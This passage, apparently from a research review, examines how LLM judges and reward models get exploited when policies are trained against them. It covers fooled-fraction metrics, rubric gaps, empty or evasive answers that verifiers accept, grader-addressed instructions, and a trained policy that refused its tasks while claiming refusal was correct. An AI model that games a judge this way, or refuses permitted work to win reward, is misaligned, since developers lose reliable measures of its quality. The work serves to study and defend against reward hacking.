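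The experiment also shows that accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading. Of these five judges, the most accurate on UltraFeedback (76.2 percent) was the least accurate on the policy's own answers (58.7 percent). Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing judges on the policy's own answers, but their judges were all trained on the same answers. The source of the test answers probably matters more when judges are trained on different data.

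Although *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, Razin and colleagues found that accuracy still protects against reward hacking later in training. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n, because only the order of the scores matters.

### Finer ratings without better accuracy

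The format of a verdict can also affect training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. The judges either marked each criterion true or false or gave a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO, using two judges, and had a larger model grade the results.

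The ratings led to a better average result in 10 of 16 comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, since chance would produce at least 10 better results about 23 percent of the time. The results differed sharply between the two judges. With GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings led to better results in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point out of 100 on average, even though the judge's accuracy fell in all four settings. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, they did so in only three of eight, even though accuracy rose in three of the four settings.

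Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help by breaking ties. With true-or-false verdicts, 26 to 38 percent of pairs of answers to the same question received equal rewards. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers whose rewards are all equal. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight settings.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without writing a critique, ties on medical questions rose from 35 to 69 percent for one policy, but the final results were no worse.

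The accuracy comparison is also less direct because the two formats were scored differently. True-or-false verdicts were marked right or wrong against the majority view of three stronger models. Ratings earned partial credit according to how close they came to the three models' average. A judge that gave 7 where the average was 9 would lose a fifth of the credit, even if both ratings would count as "true" in the other format. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the change in scoring.

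Accuracy and usefulness sometimes moved together. When the judge assessed all the criteria in a single call instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons.

### Too few judges, too close together

A correlation based on nine judges is very imprecise: if the measured value is 0.77, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling dialogues, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The paper treats this as evidence that its benchmark predicts better, but the difference could reverse if a few reward models changed places in the ranking. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Correlations that low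 don't establish a link unless the sample is much larger than is usual in this field.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if their scores are almost the same. When a study includes only judges from a narrow range of scores, a correlation r shrinks to about

r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

where u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. With the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16, a group with a fifth of the spread would have a correlation of only about 0.33. A study of the best reward models can therefore find a weak correlation even if the benchmark works well across the full range, while adding a few terrible reward models can make the same benchmark look excellent. Developers usually choose among good candidates, so the correlation within the narrow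 group is the more relevant one for them.

*R-Align* (2026) compared LLM judges whose accuracy on one benchmark was between 73 and 76 percent. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a stricter score that also checks the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.95. Checking the reasons may reveal judges that reach the right verdict by luck or through a shortcut, but a correlation that high needs to be confirmed with other judges.

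Another way to improve the benchmark score is to give less weight to errors that would do no harm in training. Shang and colleagues weighted accuracy this way. Their measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### A good policy doesn't prove that the judge held up

Most of these studies measure how good the final policy is, which is different from how far it exploited the judge. With both scores on the same scale, one could measure exploitation as

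exploitation = rise in the judge's score − rise in the gold score

Training against a badly flawed judge can still produce a good policy if it stops before the policy learns to exploit the flaws. Malik and colleagues tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint. If a policy had reached 60 points and then collapsed, their table would still show 60. The nine reward models with almost identical PPO results could therefore differ greatly in how long a policy could train against them before its score fell. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, by contrast, include the decline after the peak.

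The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues put even less optimization pressure on the judges. The reward models scored only answers that Llama had written before training, so the policy could not discover new flaws in the reward models by trial and error.

A poor result doesn't prove exploitation either. In the PPO experiment, a policy trained with one of the Llama-based reward models scored 54.5 points, compared with 54.1 before training. The policy may have learned to earn higher scores from the reward model without doing better on the tests, or it may have learned very little. The reward model's scores during training would help distinguish these cases, because they would rise substantially only in the first.

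Razin and colleagues tracked both the training judge's score and the gold score. Of the four public reward models they compared, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance for every policy. The high variance made the policy learn quickly, and the scores RM-Gemma-2B gave rose the most during training. The gold scores didn't rise correspondingly, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate and much of what the policy learned raised only that model's scores.

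Researchers can also look for exploitation in the answers themselves. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more for the final result than its RewardBench score.

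## What happens to judges while models are trained against them?

When researchers train a policy against a fixed judge, the judge usually accepts more and more of the policy's answers, while their true quality rises much less, stays flat or falls. Some judges are fooled much more than others, and in several experiments the judges that were more accurate beforehand were fooled less. The evidence is clearest in mathematics, where an answer key shows whether the policy has improved. On open-ended tasks, researchers usually rely on another model as the gold judge, and a policy can learn to fool that model too.

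### Mathematics with an answer key

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge was given a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The judges were eight ordinary chat models whose weights did not change during training. Wang did two to four GRPO runs for each of 12 judge–policy pairs.

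Before training, the two policies solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems. Average accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 points, about one standard error, for any pair of policy and judge, and it fell with most of the weaker judges. Yet the judges accepted a larger share of the answers to these same problems in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance. Qwen2.5 3B accepted 57 percent of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91 percent after, while that policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent.

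Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23 to 47 percent, but a developer who watched only those problems would have overestimated how much the policies had learned. Wang examined four of these pairs and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like the answers it was already most likely to give, and that those answers had hardly improved.

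To measure how far each judge gave way, Wang set a threshold at which it accepted 80 percent of the policy's correct answers at the start, then tracked its false-positive rate (FPR):

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training. The result is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 16.1 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 47 percent in steps 101 to 150, which gives

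(0.47 − 0.161) / (1 − 0.161) = 0.37

The table shows the seven judges that trained the smaller policy. Discrimination is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measured on the policy's own answers before training. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Discrimination | Wrong answers accepted | Fooled fraction | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
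| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less often. The rank correlation between discrimination and the fooled fraction is −0.69 over all 12 pairs and −0.89 over the seven in the table. This is the best evidence so far that a judge's performance on clean data predicts how well it resists being fooled when a model is trained against it. Wang also measured the judge's own failures against an answer key, not just the quality of the final policy.

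The definition of the fooled fraction doesn't explain the correlation either. If two judges end up accepting the same share of wrong answers, the one that started out stricter gets the higher fooled fraction, so the measure slightly disadvantages good judges.

The prediction is still rough. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is probably too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same discrimination but fooled fractions of 0.82 and 0.67. Even the best judge came to accept wrong answers nearly three times as often. All the judges were off-the-shelf models that answered without reasoning. Wang cites evidence that policies still exploit more accurate mathematics judges, especially fine-tuned ones.

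The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5 7B accepted it. Among 220 accepted answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127) or an arithmetic error (54). In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected. The policies were exploiting the judges' errors in mathematics rather than a preference for some cue, so a test that added length or citations to answers would have missed the weakness.

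### What the controls show

To check whether a poor training recipe had kept the policies from improving, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress with the other rewards was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it may have been unable to learn much from this recipe even with a perfect judge. But its accuracy barely changed with the answer key, so the recipe alone doesn't explain the drop to 2 percent with OLMo 2 1B.

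Wang also looked for a better predictor than discrimination. Of eight candidates, the best on the first eight pairs was a measure of how the chance of a correct answer changes with the judge's raw score. It had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well the judges held up, compared with 0.76 for discrimination. Wang then fixed predictions for three new judges before training the smaller policy against them. Discrimination put all three in the right order, while the new measure got one of the three comparisons wrong. Since random guessing would order three judges correctly one time in six, the test is inconclusive. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) instead predicts the exploitation of individual flaws from their exposure.

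### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems improved at first, reaching 72.6 percent, then fell while its reward kept rising, as in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the answer key. Training on the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3 percent.

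The proposed remedy was a debate in which the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge read both sides before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, which closed 45 percent of the gap to training on the answer key, and stayed near its peak for much longer. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, which alone would slow both learning and hacking.

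The debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections in full.

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that weakening the judge further sped it up. Wang compared two sets of judge-policy pairs to test whether the gap in ability determines how quickly reward hacking develops. In both sets, it developed sooner when the judge had the larger advantage over its policy, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined the speed. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own skill, and none of them had a judge clearly weaker than the policy.

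### Similar agreement, opposite results

Agreement was a much poorer guide in an experiment with fine-tuned judges and no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before GRPO training.

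The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps against each main type of judge. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores during training |
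|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Peak, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Keep rising |

In every row, the policies eventually got close to the maximum score from their training judge. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, and the policy's scores from the gold judge would have collapsed. The two judges with agreement of about 86 led to opposite results. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original policy with the 14B judge, and none prevented the collapse.

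Agreement was more informative among judges of the same type. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. When 8B judges imitated short, medium or long reasoning, their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, and the policies trained against them did better on average when the reasoning was longer.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

The rising scores in the last two rows don't necessarily mean that training against reasoning judges produced better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently declined the task and claimed that refusing was the right response. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even though its prompt included a warning about answers designed to win a high score. More specific warnings didn't help.

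The same policy also did well on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 picked its answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 percent of the time, placing this 8B model above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2 percent. The policy scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, about as well as OpenAI's o3.

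These figures already include a statistical correction for style, so a correction like AlpacaEval's for length is not enough. The weakness extends beyond gpt-oss-120b, since Arena-Hard used a different judge, different prompts and a different format. But the policies based on Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

Part of the problem is what a gold judge can measure when it is itself a model. If all scores are on the same scale, the amount by which a training judge overrates an answer is

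overrating = (training score − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

Comparing two judges shows only the first difference. If an answer fools both judges equally, that difference is zero and the policy appears not to have exploited anything.

Imitation may make this more likely. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies some of its weaknesses too, so a policy trained against it would tend to find answers that fool both models. That would explain why imitation mattered more than agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning makes it more effective. This is correct if the goal is to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but their results don't show that such a judge is harder to manipulate.

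### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three outside judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same criteria.

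Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
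| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge with higher agreement on the untrained policy's answers held up much better during training. This fits Wang's result, although the comparison covers only two judges, whose agreement was already far apart before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

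The stable results for gpt-oss-120b might not have lasted in a longer run. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool the same model, but their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before increasing sharply, and the medical runs ended after about 475. However, steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and separate criteria may be harder to exploit than one overall score.

A rubric can also be incomplete, even when the judge applies it correctly. To separate this problem from judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant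 and much less concise.

The rubrics largely explain why. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore gain by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. However, some of the preference for the original policy may come from the prompt without a rubric, which listed conciseness as a criterion and instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

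Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to detect when real progress ended without using an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through the run, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, even though GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end. The method can suggest when to stop training, but it can't detect gaps in the rubric.

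### Two judges and a changing rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used two judges to track a policy throughout training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the policy on a separate benchmark. They didn't use the gold judge for training because it cost about 20 times as much per token.

When a Qwen3 8B policy was trained on medical questions, its gold score and its score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, mostly because GPT-4o-mini's score rose; the gold score fell by only a few points. In science, the gold score fell much further, by about 22 points from its peak.

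Yang and colleagues treat the divergence, rather than the size of the gap, as the sign of hacking. A gold judge that always scored 20 points lower would produce a large gap without any hacking, but a constant difference can't make one score fall while the other rises. The test fails if the gold judge's bias changes with the policy, for example because it marks down a style that becomes more common during training. The answers also support the hacking explanation, since late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

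The remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step:

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept for this step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", earns a reward only in the steps that keep that criterion.

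The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8B policy. The gap is the training judge's score minus the gold score.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: gold score | Medicine: gap | Science: gold score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores with dropout were similar in medicine and slightly higher in science, so it mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. Removing 60 percent of the medical criteria was worse than removing none.

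The medical gains may be partly noise, because only one setting was run twice. In that setting, the 4B policy was trained on medical questions with half the criteria removed, and its gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1 percent. The run with all the criteria scored 23.2. The 3-point difference between runs with the same settings is larger than the 8B policy's 2-point gain in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

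Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If three criteria reward the same behavior and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block. They report gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout across all six combinations of subject and policy size. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

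### Choosing a gold judge

A gold judge can be used to define what counts as a good answer or to test whether answers have actually improved. A fairly weak model is good enough for the first purpose, which is how Gao and colleagues used a gold judge in their experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which the gold judge is either GPT-4.1 Nano or an updated version of a Skywork reward model that had done worse than chance on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. An improvement in that setup means that the gold judge gives the policy's answers higher scores. To show that the answers are actually better, the gold judge also has to resist whatever the policy has learned.

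Picking a gold judge from another model family offers limited protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained it to produce the ones it accepted. Its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent because the setup suppressed its reasoning, but the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent. Two judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward. Llama 3.1 8B went from accepting 48 percent to 57 percent, and Gemma 3 12B from 76 percent to 92 percent. Even a panel of three model families that had to be unanimous accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent.

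How often wrong answers that fool one judge also fool another seems to depend on the judges. When Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 1.5B, it accepted them hardly more often than other wrong answers. It was more vulnerable to some of the answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges.

Having the judge solve the problem independently helped much more than changing the model. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that recomputed the answer while it could see the policy's solution accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent, because it then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This works for problems with a single correct answer, but not for creative writing, where two good answers can be completely different.

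| Standard | Where it served as the check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Wang; Kenton and colleagues; Zhou | Covers only tasks with checkable answers |
| One stronger model | Liu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | The policy may learn to fool it too |
| Panel of models | Mahmoud and colleagues | Its members may share weaknesses |
| People | Mahmoud and colleagues, to check the panel | Slow, costly and sometimes easy to mislead |

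Answer keys are the most reliable of these, but the software that compares answers with them can make mistakes. Some of Wang's policies stopped writing the final answer in the expected format, and the first version of the software marked correct answers as wrong. Of 300 answers that the judges accepted but a more lenient version marked as wrong, 17 were correct, 12 of them from a single judge–policy pair. Answer keys also don't show whether the reasoning was sound.

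Human labels can show whether a panel deserves more trust than the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per subject. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its accuracy on passes and fails so that the more common label doesn't dominate. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel was no better by this measure. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports ranking it as the weaker training judge.

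The experts labeled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge. The evidence for trusting the panel is therefore its agreement with people on clean data, and that agreement may not carry over to training. A better check would have experts label answers from the end of training, especially those that the training judge and the panel both rate highly. Even a small sample can help, since 100 answers were enough for Liu and colleagues to see that their high-scoring policy was refusing its tasks.

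## Can a test before training show which flaw a model will exploit?

A test before training can partly show this if researchers know which flaws to look for. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 patterns of empty or evasive answers. Before each training run, they estimated each pattern's exposure from how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation.

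### Judges that accept empty answers

The patterns come from earlier work on model-based verifiers, which are LLM judges that compare an answer with a known correct one. Developers use them because rule-based programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that these programs rejected 14 percent of correct mathematics answers on average.

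They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with each of two small judges, which rechecked whatever the program had rejected. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B off the shelf. The other was the same model fine-tuned for verification, which raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49 to 62 percent and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct. But training with the fine-tuned judge gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while those from GPT-4o, which checked 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. At its best checkpoint, it averaged 55.6 points on six benchmarks. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge averaged 57.3 and showed no sign of hacking.

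In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding the same problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to short phrases that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. The researchers then tested several judges with ten such answers on questions from five datasets. They also used Cohen's κ to measure how closely the judges agreed with humans on 500 ordinary answers.

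| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it accepted empty answers five times as often. The agreement test was unlikely to reveal this, because an untrained policy almost never submits just a punctuation mark. Zhao and colleagues made the last judge in the table by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a verification dataset plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labeled wrong. This nearly eliminated the weakness without reducing agreement.

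A judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt as well as its model. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on six similar types of pattern, it accepted at most 1.3 percent of any type. Their prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense, while Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt included the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on a set of general reasoning questions. A test that uses a different prompt from the one used in training can therefore be badly misleading.

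Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. xVerify, the verifier that resisted best in Huang and colleagues' tests, gives its verdict without reasoning first. When they trained a policy against it, the rewards xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Skipping the reasoning can't fully explain this resistance, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts when it accepted 66.8 percent of empty answers. xVerify's training for this specific task probably matters more.

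Model-based verifiers also tend to accept too many ordinary wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

### What the policy produces and what the judge accepts

One of Huang and colleagues' results was puzzling. The off-the-shelf DeepSeek judge accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several categories of empty answer, yet the policy didn't exploit it. They suspected that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. Exposure offers another explanation, since the policy may rarely have written such answers. Lyu and colleagues express it as the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern initially earns per training step:

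exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the pattern's share of the starting policy's answers, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. For example, with 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns

256 × 0.015 × 0.60 = 2.3 rewards per step,

while one that the policy produces 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns

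256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 rewards per step.

The 14 patterns include stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, instructions addressed to the grader, and openings with no solution after them. The policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, produced a pattern on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns through fine-tuning. They trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three seeds, so a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another while the judge's response to it stayed the same.

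The researchers measured each judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy to estimate p. Then they trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the verdict of one of seven judges as the only reward. A hidden answer key showed which accepted answers were wrong. They counted a pattern as exploited if, in two consecutive evaluations, the share of answers that showed the pattern and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points.

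### How well exposure predicted exploitation

Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs with exploitation. The false-positive rate alone predicted it in six, and how often the policy initially used each pattern predicted it in two. In five of the runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that ranked highest on neither measure but had the highest product of the two.

The researchers also tested whether exposure separates exploited patterns from all the others. They used the AUROC, the chance that a random exploited pattern gets a higher score than a random unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5. Over the 24 runs with the four main judges, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for frequency. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate is small because many of the comparisons involve patterns the judge almost never accepts,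 which either score will rule out. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the patterns that fool the judge.

Judge accuracy had an AUROC of 0.379, so predicting that less accurate judges would be easier to exploit was worse than guessing. The table shows why. It covers the runs on hard problems, the only ones in which the policy exploited a judge.

| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | Runs with exploitation |
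|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |

The first and third judges are the two that Huang and colleagues compared. Although both faced the same starting policies, the more accurate one again did worse, accepting a lone symbol on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the other. Accuracy was unlikely to predict well in this comparison, because a judge has the same accuracy score for every pattern and all four judges were very accurate. It might still distinguish a good judge from a poor one.

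The lowest exposure at which the policy exploited a pattern in the main runs was 1.92 rewards per step. Exploitation may just take longer at lower exposure, so this figure is not a safety limit. In an experiment described in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter policy received a hidden bonus for using a certain word. One such word appeared in only 0.16 percent of the policy's stories at first, or about once every five training steps, but in 47.7 percent after 100 steps. Words that began at 0.31 and 7.81 percent passed 50 percent after 45 and 11 steps. The experiment used no LLM judge and a learning rate 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues', so the speeds aren't comparable, but it shows that initially rare patterns can become common during training.

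### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula for when exploitation begins, with x as the exposure in rewards per step and t as the training step:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 · log x

The exponent is close to −1, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time before a pattern takes off. The example pattern, with 2.3 rewards per step, would take off around step 120, though this estimate could be off by a factor of almost two in either direction.

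They then recorded predictions for ten new runs. In four, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Blocking the pattern that most often fooled the judge didn't change what the policy exploited. Blocking the pattern the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the policy switched to another pattern.

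In the other six runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3.0 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower value for one of exposure's two factors. The table shows one run of each pair, with each pattern's initial frequency, false-positive rate and exposure.

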